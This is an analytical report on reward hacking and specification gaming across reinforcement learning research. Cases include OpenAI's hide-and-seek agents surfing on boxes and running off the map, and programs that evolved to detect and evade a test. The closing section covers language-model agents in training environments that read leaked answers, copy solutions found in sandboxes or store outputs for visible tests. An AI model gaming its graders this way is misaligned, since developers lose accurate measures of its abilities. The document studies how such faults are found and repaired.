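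Random armies would not have prevented either of the earlier exploits, because any Protoss enemy has shields to farm and a unit can walk off the field from almost any starting position. The blind test might have given a warning of the handover, though, since an agent needs to see very little to keep walking in one direction. The main text of *SMACv2* mentions neither exploit, although Samvelyan and Foerster also co-wrote it.

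Publishing the repair as a new benchmark let scores on the original SMAC keep their meaning, which avoided one of the difficulties of the Atari rule changes. The 2019 rules were meant to protect those scores by forbidding users to alter the game's mechanics, the maps, the time limits or the agents' observations. Another group nevertheless changed the observations to improve its results. Ellis and colleagues did not adopt those changes, because the group had edited SMAC's code directly instead of adding a separate layer on top, which left the code "unmanageably complicated".

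## Hide-and-seek: which exploits were repaired and which were kept

Unlike the opponents in SMAC, which followed fixed, handwritten rules, the opponents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment also learned. When one team found an exploit, the other might learn to counter it before any researcher stepped in. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), who described the experiment in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, wanted to see how far competition alone would push agents towards using tools. They repaired one exploit by changing the reward and counted another among their main results.

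### The game

The game runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine often used in robotics research. One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with randomly generated rooms, movable boxes and ramps. An agent moves by applying a force to itself. It can grab an object in front of it and drag it along, or lock it in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

Each episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 40%, or 96 steps, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything, so the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the arena. In each remaining step, the hiders receive +1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. Neither side earns anything for touching a box or a ramp.

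Both teams learn through self-play, using a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When the seekers find a way into the hiders' shelter, the hiders start losing points and training pushes them to build a better one, which gives the seekers a new problem. The word "autocurricula" in the paper's title refers to this succession of problems, which arises without a designer having to write it.

Self-play also makes exploits harder to detect. In a game with one learner, such as CoastRunners, an exploit shows up as a high score. In hide-and-seek, one team's gain is the other's loss, and the scores drift back once the losing team adapts. If the hiders are hidden for half of the 144 steps, both teams average zero, whether they are moving aimlessly or using tools skillfully. OpenAI's blog post *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction* (2019) warns that tracking reward is not enough in such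 games. It adds that statistics such as how far the boxes moved can also be ambiguous, so somebody still has to watch the agents play.

### Six stages

Baker and colleagues counted six stages of play in their main version of the game. The episode counts below are running totals. The last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the rest from OpenAI.

| Stage | Episodes so far | Team that changes its play | New behaviour |
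|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start of training | Both | Running away and chasing |
| 2 | About 25 million | Hiders | Building forts from boxes and walls |
| 3 | About 100 million | Seekers | Using ramps to get over the walls |
| 4 | About 110 million | Hiders | Moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them |
| 5 | About 380 million | Seekers | Riding on top of boxes to the hiders' shelter |
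| 6 | About 458 million | Hiders | Locking all the boxes before building the shelter |

According to Quanta Magazine, the first four stages did not surprise the researchers, who suspected after the fourth that the agents had finished developing. After another 270 million episodes, the seekers began to ride on boxes, which the team calls box surfing. The rule that made this possible had been in the game since the first episode. If the team had stopped training at 150 million episodes, it would have seen plausible behaviour and had no reason to suspect a problem with the arena.

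OpenAI reports that runs with smaller batches of experience, of 8,000 and 16,000, never reached even the fourth stage in their allotted episodes. Pan and colleagues later found that some exploits appear only above a certain network size, and the hide-and-seek runs suggest that too little training can also keep an exploit from appearing.

### Hiders that ran away

Baker and colleagues gave agents that left the arena a penalty of −10, applied outside a square 18 metres wide. Where they introduce the penalty, they present it as a routine measure, explaining only that it is meant to keep the agents' behaviour within a reasonable space. The blog post gives the same reason in nearly the same words.

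According to the captions to OpenAI's videos, which the technology site Packt Hub reproduced, hiders that faced no penalty for leaving the play area "in rare cases" learned to take a box and run with it endlessly. The box blocks the seekers' view, and the hiders have a head start of 96 steps. The paper's closing discussion also lists hiders running away behind boxes among the exploits the team encountered, but it does not connect this behavior with the penalty.

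In a fuller account, Dharna and colleagues write that the floor in early builds was endless, so hiders could grab a movable wall and run backwards with it, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. They write that the hiders would "always win" this way, while OpenAI describes the behaviour as occurring "in rare cases". Both could be true if hiders learned the trick only occasionally but won every time once they had. Neither Dharna and colleagues nor OpenAI reports how many training runs went this way.

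The penalty is large compared with anything else in the game. The paper's other rewards arrive at every step, and if the penalty does too, a hider's reward per step looks like this:

| Position | All hiders hidden | A hider seen |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the square | +1 | −1 |
| Outside the square | −9 | −11 |

A hider does better standing in full view inside the square than hiding perfectly outside it. This holds for episodes of any length because the penalty for staying outside grows in proportion to the time spent there. The finishing bonus in the invented boat race did not grow with the length of the episode, so longer episodes brought the loop back. A single 10-point penalty for leaving the square would have been nearly useless, since a hider could take it once, run for the rest of the episode and still earn up to 134 points.

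Potential-based shaping could not have stopped the running, which really was an excellent policy under the original reward.

Dharna and colleagues credit a second repair, walls added around the playing space, with stopping the running. They describe the penalty as "presumably" a backup in case the agents escaped, which suggests that they were guessing about its purpose. In its caption, OpenAI attributes the running to the absence of a penalty and doesn't mention walls. The caption was written at the time of the experiment by the people who ran it, so the evidence is stronger for the penalty as the repair, though the walls probably helped.

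An appendix to the paper contains some indirect evidence about walls. In simpler versions of the game without walls, the agents got stuck after two or four stages. In some of these, the hiders fled behind movable shields, a milder form of the original exploit. This fits the idea that walls discourage running, since barricading a room is a better option for a hider than fleeing. But it only weakly supports Dharna and colleagues' account, because the simpler versions also varied less from episode to episode, and the walls in the main game include the inner walls of rooms as well as any outer boundary. Baker and colleagues used the comparison to study which conditions produce more stages, not to test a repair.

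The direct test would have been to train agents in the same game several times with the penalty and several times without it, then count the runs in which hiders ran away. OpenAI called the behaviour rare, so it evidently had some runs in which hiders ran away and some in which they didn't, but it published no counts.

### Why a seeker can ride a box

By the fifth stage, the hiders have pushed the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them. A locked ramp can't move, but agents can still climb it. The seekers learn to drag a box to a ramp, walk up it and step onto the box, which is too high to climb from the floor. They then travel across the arena on the box, look over the walls of the shelter and drop in.

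The journey across the arena should be impossible. A person standing on a crate cannot carry it across a room by pushing against it, because every push on the person produces an equal push on the crate in the other direction. If the person's feet push the crate backwards with force F, the crate pushes the person forwards with force F, and the total on the pair is

F − F = 0.

Only something outside the pair, such as a wall or the floor, can give the two of them a steady push forwards.

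The agents in hide-and-seek do not push against anything. Baker and colleagues explain that the movement action applies a force directly to the agent, whether or not it is touching the ground. If the agent is also grabbing the box beneath it, the box has to come along. The pair then accelerates at

a = (F − friction) / (m + M),

where m is the agent's mass and M is the box's. Suppose, to make up some numbers, that the force is 100 newtons, friction takes away 20, and the agent and the box each have a mass of 20 kilograms. They accelerate at 80/40 = 2 metres per second squared. That is about what the agent would get by dragging the same box along the floor behind it, apart from the extra friction caused by its weight on the box. Under these rules, riding a box is hardly harder than pulling one.

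Surfing was possible because of the movement rule that OpenAI's team chose, which applies an outside force to the agent's body. Dharna and colleagues describe surfing as a bug in the physics simulator, which is slightly inaccurate because MuJoCo computed the effects of that force correctly. The rule is a sensible shortcut for an agent that stays on the floor, since modeling legs would slow every simulation step and make learning much harder. It fails only when the agent stands on a movable object and holds on to it.

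Letting agents push only while they touch the floor, the obvious repair, would strand an agent halfway up a ramp, and the ramps were there for agents to climb. Letting agents push while they touch any surface would make the ramps usable again, but it would also bring back surfing. A more careful repair would apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent stands on, as real feet do. A cruder one would forbid an agent to grab the object underneath it, so the agent would slide off the edge of the box. Either looks like a modest change to the environment, but the team reported neither and kept the behaviour.

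### Two descriptions of the same behaviour

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* presents surfing in its results as the fifth of six stages and a surprising sign of how far competition can drive learning. Its closing discussion instead describes surfing as exploiting a small inaccuracy in the environment, and lists preventing such unwanted behaviour as a subject for future research. OpenAI's blog post also presents surfing in both ways, first as one of the stages and then in the captions on surprising behaviours, next to the endless running. OpenAI writes there that agents quite often exploit an environment or a physics engine "in an unintended way".

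Bowen Baker, who led the project and later studied reward hacking in language models, tended to describe the exploits positively in interviews. He told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing to appear but that it was "exciting when it did". Benson (2019) reported in the online magazine Inverse that Baker said surfing had probably surprised the team most. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* presents the agents' glitches as a hopeful sign that such systems may one day solve problems that people cannot.

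The two descriptions are compatible if the paper's claim is about learning. Krakovna and colleagues argued that a loophole does no harm when the purpose is to compare learning algorithms, and something similar applies here. Baker and colleagues wanted to know whether competition keeps producing new problems and new solutions. Surfing is good evidence that it does. After a long period in which play seemed to have settled, the seekers learned to combine a ramp, a box and a grip in the right order, even though none of these was part of the reward.

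The paper also concludes that competition leads to physically grounded skills of the sort that matter to people, but surfing is much weaker evidence for this. The team compared its agents with others rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations. Those agents moved objects about with little apparent purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. Forts and ramps support the paper's conclusion, but a seeker gliding across the floor on a crate doesn't, because no person or robot could do the same.

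The count of six stages also depends on the exploit. The hiders' sixth stage is a response to the seekers' fifth, so correcting the movement rule would have removed both, at least in the form Baker and colleagues describe. That would have left four stages, all of which the team had more or less expected. The agents might have found something else, possibly more interesting, in the following 350 million episodes, but nobody has reported running the experiment with the corrected rule.

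The paper explains in its results that surfing depends on the movement rule, and its discussion calls the behaviour unwanted.

### An opponent's answer and a researcher's repair

The hiders eventually stopped the surfing by locking every box during the preparation phase, before they built their shelter. No researcher had to notice the exploit, work out its cause or write any code. The hiders took roughly 78 million episodes to do this. Baker told Benson that the whole run of nearly 500 million games lasted five days, so at an even pace the hiders needed less than a day.

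Locking the boxes prevents surfing without repairing the movement rule that allows it. The defense works only if the hiders lock every box, of which there may be as many as nine, within 96 steps. If they miss one, the seekers may be able to surf again. Changing the movement rule would prevent surfing even if the hiders did nothing. Anyone who reused the arena for a task without hiders would lose the protection, because it exists only in the hiders' policy.

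An opponent also does not know which behaviours the designers wanted. The hiders locked the ramps at stage four, when the seekers were using them as intended, and locked the boxes at stage six, when the seekers were exploiting a flaw. They learned to do both because the seekers' behaviour lost them points. A researcher would have kept the seekers' use of the ramps and might have removed the exploit.

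Some exploits leave the opponent with no effective response. When seekers start 96 steps behind a hider who carries a shield across an endless floor, they have little to learn from losing, because nothing they try makes much difference. This may be why the team repaired the running exploit but kept surfing, which prolonged the contest instead of ending it at its first stage. Baker and colleagues do not give this reason, but it fits an experiment meant to see how long the contest would continue.

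Like many human repairs, the hiders' defenses were incomplete. They locked the ramps at the edge of the arena, which stopped the seekers from moving them to the shelter. This worked for 270 million episodes, but the seekers could still climb the locked ramps, and they began bringing boxes to them.

### Ramps through walls and seekers in the air

Both teams found flaws in how the simulator handles collisions. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps. Dharna and colleagues explain that a hider pushed the ramp into a corner of the play area at the right angle, and the ramp passed through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to an OpenAI post of 17 September 2019 that Tech Monitor (2019) reproduced.

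The vanishing ramps and flying seekers are closer to true simulator faults than surfing is. MuJoCo calculates motion in small time steps and lets colliding bodies overlap slightly before it pushes them apart. The overlap normally goes unnoticed, but if an agent wedges an object into a corner hard enough, it can grow until the object comes out on the other side of the wall. A strong correction can also throw a body into the air. OpenAI's captions attribute the vanishing ramps to "contact physics" but give no further detail, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed for the ramps, and more speculative for the flying seekers.

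The hiders' trick of removing ramps from the arena is a defensive exploit. It serves the same purpose as the legitimate fourth-stage strategy, keeping the ramps away from the seekers, but it works better because seekers can still climb a locked ramp and step from it onto a box, whereas they cannot use a ramp outside the arena. If the hiders had come to rely on this trick in every game, the seekers could not have reached the top of a box, and surfing might never have appeared. Here, the hiders' response to an intended strategy was itself a fault that a researcher might want to repair.

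Neither the paper nor the blog post reports a correction to the collisions. The closest thing to a repair was in a smaller version of the game, called quadrant, where Baker and colleagues also penalised taking objects outside the play area. That would remove the incentive to push a ramp through the wall, although the ramp could still go through. The paper presents the penalty as a rule of that version and does not link it to the vanishing ramps, so it may have had another purpose, such as keeping boxes within reach. Baker and colleagues appear to have done nothing to prevent the seekers' launches.

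| Exploit | Team | What made it possible | Researchers' change | Opponents' answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endless running behind a box | Hiders | Unlimited floor and a head start | Penalty of −10; walls too, by a later account | None reported |
| Box surfing | Seekers | Agents can push themselves while off the ground | None reported | Locking all the boxes |
| Ramps pushed through walls | Hiders | Collision errors | Penalty for objects outside, in the quadrant version only | None reported |
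| Launching off a ramp | Seekers | Probably collision errors | None reported | None reported |

Only surfing became one of the six stages. The ramp tricks may have been too rare or too unreliable to change how the other team played, since both depend on hitting a wall at the right angle. If so, the list of stages favours exploits that work consistently and would omit a fault that works in one game out of fifty. Such faults are also the hardest to find by watching, because a seeker that flies in one video out of fifty is easy to mistake for an accident.

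### Penalties that only delay a behaviour

By the calculations above, the −10 penalty makes hiding outside the square worse than standing in full view inside it. A weaker penalty may only slow training down. In an invented example, hiders who have to protect food from the seekers learn to trap the seekers in a corner. This does protect the food, so it is not clearly an exploit. But it would end the contest, much as the endless running did, because a trapped seeker has few ways to practise anything new.

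The researchers therefore charge the hiders a small cost for pushing a seeker against a wall, and in another run a larger one. Neither cost outweighs what the hiders gain from the trap, so trapping remains the best policy. But clumsy early attempts now lose points, and the hiders take longer to learn it. The invented figures might look like this:

| Cost of pushing a seeker against a wall | Time steps of training before the hiders learn the trap |
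|---|---|
| None | 40 billion |
| Small | 80 billion |
| Larger | 160 billion |

Such a delay is easy to mistake for a repair. With a budget of 50 billion steps, the team would see the trap only in the run without a penalty, and could reasonably report that the small penalty worked. With 100 billion, it would see the small penalty fail and conclude it needed the larger one. After another 60 billion steps, it would see the larger one fail too.

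## How the repairs were reported

Readers can tell when a penalty only delays an exploit if the team publishes what it changed, how long it trained, and the results with and without the change. The table shows how much of this information became public for the main exploits in the earlier sections.

| Exploit | Researchers' repair | Where they disclosed it | Scores with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
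| Bicycle rides in circles | General formula for shaping rewards | Main text of another team's paper, a year later | No, but a proof |
| Boat loops in a lagoon | None reported | Not applicable | No |
| Q*bert agents bait enemies and trigger a bug | None reported | Not applicable | No |
| Program memorises Atari games | Sticky actions | Main text | Yes, on five games |
| Go-Explore stays in the treasure room | Training on recordings without the bug | Paper | No |
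| Robot arm flips the brick | A different measuring point, by implication | Main text and video | No |
| Robot hand blocks the camera's view | White lines in the scene | Blog post only | No |
| Pong agent rallies without scoring | Human feedback throughout training | Main text | Yes |
| Plasma controller strains the reactor | Limits on the use of some coils | Interview | No |
| Doom agent makes fireballs vanish | Higher temperature | Main text | Yes, at five settings |
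| StarCraft agents farm shields | A patch, with no details | Recollection, seven years later | No |
| StarCraft agents hand over control | New boundary logic | Recollection, seven years later | No |
| StarCraft agents win without looking | Random armies and starting positions | Main text of a follow-up paper | Yes |
| Hiders run away with a box | Penalty, and perhaps walls | Penalty in the paper, its purpose in blog captions, walls seven years later | No |
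| Seekers ride on boxes | None reported | Not applicable | No |

Researchers repaired the fault in 12 of these 15 cases but published scores with and without the repair in only four. In those four papers, the repair was part of what the researchers set out to measure. Sticky actions and random StarCraft armies were proposals for new test rules, so their inventors had to show that they worked. The temperature and the timing of human feedback were settings the teams deliberately varied. In most of the other cases, the repair was a step towards another goal, such as stacking a brick, and the team published the result of that work.

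Comparing agents trained before and after the repair would often have taken little extra work, since the team had usually already trained an agent under the faulty rules. A saved training curve from that run would at least show how soon the exploit appeared and how much reward it earned. A fair comparison requires several agents trained under each set of rules, though, and a team has little reason to train them once the problem seems to be gone.

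### What the collections record

Researchers who want to learn from other people's exploits mostly turn to collections of them. Krakovna and colleagues compiled DeepMind's list from older lists and examples that other researchers sent in, and it had around 60 entries in April 2020. An April 2024 copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, the newest from 2021.

The copy has eight columns: a title, a description, a video or image, the authors, the original source, whoever passed the example on, and a link for each of the last two. It has no column for repairs, and only three of the 62 descriptions mention one, in passing. The entry on the vanishing fireballs, for example, quotes the exploit at length but leaves out the temperature. Leaving out repairs suits the list's purpose, since the accompanying essay uses it to show the size of the problem and to argue for more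 research. But it makes the list less useful to someone who has found an exploit and wants to know what others tried.

One of the three descriptions reports both the repair and its failure, which the others could also have done. In a 2001 experiment, a researcher wanted to prevent digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, from evolving to copy faster. The researcher measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test and deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped copying when they received the test's inputs. The researcher then randomised those inputs so that the organisms could no longer detect the test. New organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up copying, so some of them passed the test and copied quickly afterwards. Dharna and colleagues describe the same experiment but stop at the first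 exploit, omitting the repair and its failure.

DeepMind took that story for its list from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which was, to its authors' knowledge, the first collection of first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. According to its abstract, practitioners had mostly told such stories to one another because the stories "rarely fit into the standard scientific narrative". The same is probably true of repairs, which fit that narrative even less well.

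Dharna and colleagues published their sequel in August 2026, widening the scope to machine learning as a whole. Of its 26 anecdotes, 16 are new and ten come from published papers, interviews and posts. An appendix gives the source of each. Eight of the 26 describe a repair, although several of the others, such as the one about Move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, involve nothing to repair. The share is about the same among the new anecdotes (five of 16) and the older ones (three of ten). None of the eight includes scores from before and after the repair.

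The most detailed of the new repair accounts concerns ACES, a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that listed skills the code did not need, and the second included those skills in its labels. The team stopped showing the comments to the second model. The account gives the cause and the repair, but not how many labels were wrong before or after the change.

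The three collections overlap a good deal, so an exploit that appears in all of them may not have been independently checked three times. Joel Lehman worked on both collections of anecdotes, Krakovna worked on DeepMind's list and the 2026 collection, and 14 of the list's 62 entries come from the 2018 collection.

Details also change in the retelling. In DeepMind's list, the bicycle circles the goal, but it actually circled its starting point. Dharna and colleagues, who set out to verify their stories, mistakenly describe CoastRunners as an Atari game. They also write that the plasma team removed the coils from the controller's possible actions, but in the interview the change sounds more like a constraint on how the controller could use them. These discrepancies hardly affect the evidence that exploits happen, but the last one matters to anyone who wants to copy the repair, because removing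 a coil and restricting its use are different changes to the task.

### Which stories people tell

Dharna and colleagues sent out a call for anecdotes in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators". They included a sample to show the length, detail and "surprise factor" they wanted. They also wrote to researchers who had told them a good story before, for instance over drinks at a conference. They mentioned in the call that AI keeps forcing researchers to close loopholes, but they did not ask contributors how they had closed theirs.

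This is a sensible way to collect surprising behaviour but a poor way to learn about repairs. A boat that catches fire while winning on points makes a better story than a changed measuring point on a brick, even if finding the right point took a week. The repairs that do get reported are likely to be ones that failed or caused new problems, like the randomised test that the digital organisms got past. A repair that worked the first time and caused no trouble has almost no chance of appearing in a collection.

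Papers describe the version that worked, so someone who reads only papers may conclude that most tasks were well designed from the start. Anecdotes have the opposite bias, and readers who rely on them may conclude that every repair leads to another exploit.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that retraining after each new exploit cannot reliably prevent later ones. Their evidence supports this, because a few clear failures are enough to show that a method is unreliable. But it can't show how often a first repair holds, which would require following a set of projects from the start and counting the uneventful outcomes too.

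### How people design rewards in practice

Studies of ordinary reward design avoid some of this selection because they do not start from a surprising result. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined the reward functions in published research on self-driving cars. They devised eight sanity checks and found flaws in nearly all the rewards they could test. Several checks concern the reward itself, such as whether its shaping is safe and whether it ranks outcomes as people would. Two others concern whether researchers arrived at the reward by trial and error and whether the paper describes the task completely.

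In a survey for the 2023 study by Booth, Knox and colleagues, 92% of practitioners said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. The grid-world part of the study showed that experts often fit their rewards too closely to the algorithm or settings they are using. So if a paper prints only the final reward, readers can't tell whether it describes the task well or merely suits one agent after many rounds of adjustment.

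Some faults go unrepaired because nobody notices them. *Marathon Environments* (Booth and Booth, 2019), which is by different researchers from the 2023 study, describes four simulated bodies that learn to hop, walk or run in Unity, a commercial game engine. It reports that bugs in the simulated worlds "would not always be apparent" because the agents learned to compensate for them. If a joint is slightly wrong, for example, an agent can learn a way of walking that allows for it and still score well.

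The researchers discovered such bugs when they moved to a more complex task and the agent failed to learn it. They then could not tell whether the problem came from the new task or from a bug that had been there for weeks. Such bugs are harder to notice than exploits because the agent does what its designers want, so watching it doesn't reveal them. Even an honest list of reported repairs therefore omits faults that nobody found.

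Booth and Booth are unusually open about the chain of repairs they made while trying to teach a humanoid to backflip. The reward at each step depended on how closely the body matched a recorded human flip. At first, the agent completed half the flip and landed on its head. The researchers then made episodes end early if the body strayed too far from the recording. In another experiment, the agent broke off the flip, landed on its arms and legs and stood up again. They attributed this to the agent learning to avoid an early ending so that it could collect reward for more steps.

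Invented numbers show why that can pay. Suppose a perfect flip takes 60 steps and earns 1 point per step. An agent that tries the flip succeeds one time in ten and otherwise ends the episode at step 25, for an average of

0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 25 = 28.5 points.

An agent that breaks off the flip and earns only 0.6 points per step for all 60 steps collects 36 points. The early ending was meant to discourage bad flips, but in this example it discourages any attempt by an agent that is still learning.

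The agent learned the backflip after the researchers updated to a test version of Unity with a better physics engine. It first completed one after 50 million training steps. By then, the researchers had also switched to a different body, changed its joints and added sensors to its heels and toes. The paper lists all these changes, which is more than most papers do, but it doesn't show which of them were necessary for the backflip.

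### A training run with a log

OpenAI kept a much better record when it trained OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. Two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and each hero makes roughly 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a single training run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. The agent beat the world champions two games to none nine days before the run ended.

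The game and the team's ideas kept changing during those ten months. Restarting after each change would have taken too long, so the team altered the network and its environment during the run, a procedure it called surgery. The team wanted the altered agent to play as well as the old one before training resumed.

The simplest case is a new piece of information, such as the time until a monster appears. Part of the network multiplies its inputs x by a table of weights W to produce y = Wx. The team added the new input z with weights of zero, which gives

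y = Wx + 0 × z = Wx.

The agent therefore plays exactly as before, and training moves the new weights away from zero if the information proves useful. New actions needed more care, because when the team first let the network decide when to buy a dead hero back into the game, it chose badly and the rest of its strategy began to adapt to those bad choices. The team learned to introduce such changes in a small share of games and raise the share slowly, backing off if the agent got worse.

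Berner and colleagues report over twenty successful surgeries, or about one every two weeks, and many failed attempts. Their log has 15 dated entries after the start, some covering several changes. The changes include new versions of Dota 2, new heroes and items, new information for the agent, and a doubling of the network's memory. Each entry also gives the training iteration and the size of the network.

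According to its caption, the log also leaves out surgeries that the team reversed and small changes to the environment, including adjustments to the reward weights. Those are the first places to look for the repair of an exploit. The paper says elsewhere that the team wrote the reward once, at the start, and made only minor changes when the game's version changed, so there may have been little to log. The paper covers the learning rate and similar settings separately, and says that in the last days before a tournament in August 2018 the team changed the learning rate hastily and without much success.

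### What the second run shows

After the match, the team trained a new agent from scratch in the final version of everything, a run it called Rerun. The compute figures are in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Ten months | Two months |
| Surgeries | Over 20 | None |
| Compute | 770 ± 50 by the champions' match | 150 ± 5 |
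| Result | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun used about a fifth of the compute that OpenAI Five did and produced a much stronger player. This is good evidence that the final skill did not depend on the particular history of changes to one network. That history may even have held OpenAI Five back, since it levelled off below the strength that Rerun reached. Berner and colleagues add that the compute figure for OpenAI Five is rough and leaves out compute used before they last chose to restart, so the real difference is probably larger.

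The changes themselves may still have been valuable, because Rerun started with all the surviving ones in place, including the larger network, the better information and a simpler schedule of settings based on ten months of experience. Berner and colleagues say they could not have trained Rerun without the lessons of the first run. Comparing the two runs shows the effect of reaching the final set-up gradually rather than starting with it. Measuring the benefit of the final set-up would take a third run, from scratch in the original set-up of June 2018, and finding out which changes mattered would take many more, each with one change missing. At two months per run, these tests would take too long to be practical.

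The team also changed four training settings during Rerun, according to a schedule. While trying to reproduce the first result, it found that one item, the Divine Rapier, could cause the agents to get steadily worse. When the team repeated the experiment with the item banned, the agents kept improving. OpenAI Five had not had this problem, and the team suspected this was because it received the item only after its five heroes had begun to share all their rewards equally. If so, the order of human changes mattered after all, at least for this item. The paper reports this in an appendix titled "Bloopers".

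None of the logged surgeries was clearly a response to an exploit. The closest case is from 18 August 2018, when the team removed what it called "cheating" observations, presumably information that a human player could not see. Removing them made the contest with people fairer, but the paper does not say that the agent had been using them in an unintended way.

A better candidate is in another appendix, not in the log. The map has three main paths, called lanes, and at one stage all five heroes stayed together in one lane and fought whoever came along. This earned more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. The team began assigning heroes to lanes at random and subtracting 0.15 points from a hero's reward for every second it spent in the wrong lane. A win was worth 5 points to each hero, so on these raw weights a hero that spent about 33 seconds in the wrong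 lane early in a game lost as many points as a win earned.

The group earned less in the long run than it could have, so the problem was a poor strategy that training had settled on too early, much like the runner on its back in Irpan's example, and not a flaw in the reward. The lane assignments still have the usual form of a repair. Unlike most of the teams in the first table, Berner and colleagues trained agents with and without the change. They found that it made little difference and concluded that it "may not have been necessary in the end".

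The comparison was made late, so the penalty might have helped in the earlier set-up where the problem arose. But the comparison should make readers more cautious about the eight untested repairs in the table. In those cases, too, somebody saw a problem, changed something and saw the problem go away. Longer training or another change made in the same week might have worked as well.

### Ordinary debugging or hidden human input

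A critic could object that unreported repairs make learning look more autonomous than it was. When a paper reports that an agent learned to stack bricks from a reward, readers tend to assume the agent did all the searching for a solution. But if people watched it fail several times and rewrote the reward after each failure, they were also searching, for a reward function that worked.

A natural reply is that every program needs debugging and no field expects researchers to list every mistake. Measuring a brick's height at the wrong point, for example, was a bug, and the team fixed it.

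The reply is convincing for claims about a finished agent, because the trained arm stacks the bricks reliably no matter how many reward functions its designers discarded.

It is weaker for claims about the method. The figure of under 10 million training steps for that task counts only training on the final reward, and the figure of about an hour of human judgement for the simulated backflip leaves out any time the team spent on runs that went wrong. Someone who applies either method to a new task will go through failed versions of their own, and the published figures do not include the steps or time those take. Where the claim is that behaviour emerged without direction, as in hide-and-seek, a penalty that rules out one strategy also helps determine which others appear.

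A team usually discovers an exploit by watching a trained agent, whereas a programmer can often find an ordinary bug by reading the code and can say what the correct code would do. The team then judges the new reward by whether the next agent looks better, which makes it easy to fit the reward to one algorithm. Readers need to know about the earlier versions of the reward to judge how likely it is that this happened.

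A short log of the changes made in response to something the agent did, with a note on whether the final agent trained from scratch under the final rules, would cover most of what matters. A full list of every change would be tedious, and few people would read it. Berner and colleagues fitted their log into a single table. Retraining their agent from scratch took two months on 1,024 GPUs and 51,200 CPUs, but most of the other experiments in this report were far smaller, and the researchers could have repeated them with a fraction of that computing power.

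## Repairs during language-model training in 2025 and 2026

Developers of language models have begun to publish some of the kinds of records that earlier teams left out. In November 2026, General Reasoning reported merging 305 fixes into its training environments during a single run. The basic fault is the same as in games and simulators, but the tasks now involve writing software and handling office documents.

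### How language models train on coding and office tasks

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. To act as an agent, it writes commands, which a program runs on an isolated virtual computer called a sandbox. The program returns the output to the model, which writes the next command. One attempt at a task can take more than a hundred commands.

Many coding tasks come from real software projects. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how developers usually build them. They search public repositories, which store a project's code and its past versions, for a reported problem and the change that fixed it. They restore the code to its state before the fix, give the model the report, and run hidden tests on the code it produces. These tests fail before the fix and pass after it, so developers treat passing them as solving the problem.

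Office tasks are harder to score this way. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on tasks involving email, calendars and documents. The reward combined programmed checks, the final state of the simulated accounts and another language model's judgement. A score of at least 0.7 out of 1 earned the full reward, while a lower score was used unchanged as the reward.

The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training compares them. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

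Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the other seven attempts),

where rᵢ is the attempt's own reward. Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one attempt copies an answer left in the sandbox and earns 1, while seven honest attempts fail and earn 0. The copying attempt has an advantage of 1 and each honest attempt has −1/7, or about −0.14. If four of the honest attempts had succeeded, copying would have had an advantage of only 1 − 4/7, or 0.43. Exploits therefore gain most on the tasks that the model can't yet solve, where it most needs honest practice.

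### Auditing 147 environments during a run

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained General Reasoning's model to work in groups. One copy of the model acts as chief executive and hires up to eight other copies as specialists. They share files and a message board, and all receive credit for the same result. The 147 environments, each a family of tasks with its own sandbox and grader, contained about 2.2 million tasks in total. Of these environments, 48 concerned software, and the rest covered subjects such as finance, science, healthcare and games.

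The team had audited the environments before training, but it discovered many types of fault only from the agents' attempts. It ran a new audit of 10,000 to 100,000 attempts every one to three days. It looked for results that should be impossible, such as an attempt with two final grades, and counted attempts lost to crashes. It also searched for suspicious actions, such as reading the grader's files, and for large groups of attempts with identical scores. It reconstructed the finished work from the three best attempts in each environment and checked what that work actually did. The team confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

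People could not have read 100,000 transcripts in three days, so software must have done most of the sorting. Zarov and colleagues write "we" throughout and do not say whether people or language models confirmed the findings and wrote the fixes.

Their counts show how many environments received at least one fix for each type of exploit or faulty reward:

| Fault | What the agent could do | Environments |
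|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference answers | Read answers or hidden test names in feedback and error messages | 60 |
| Constant answers | Earn much of the score by always giving the same answer | 16 |
| Delegation | Call existing software in a program meant to be written from scratch | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | Find the answer in the sandbox, the project's history or online | 14 |
| Poor reward design | Earn more by issuing more commands, or as much by losing as by winning | 11 |
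| Lookup tables | Store the right outputs for the visible tests | 2 |

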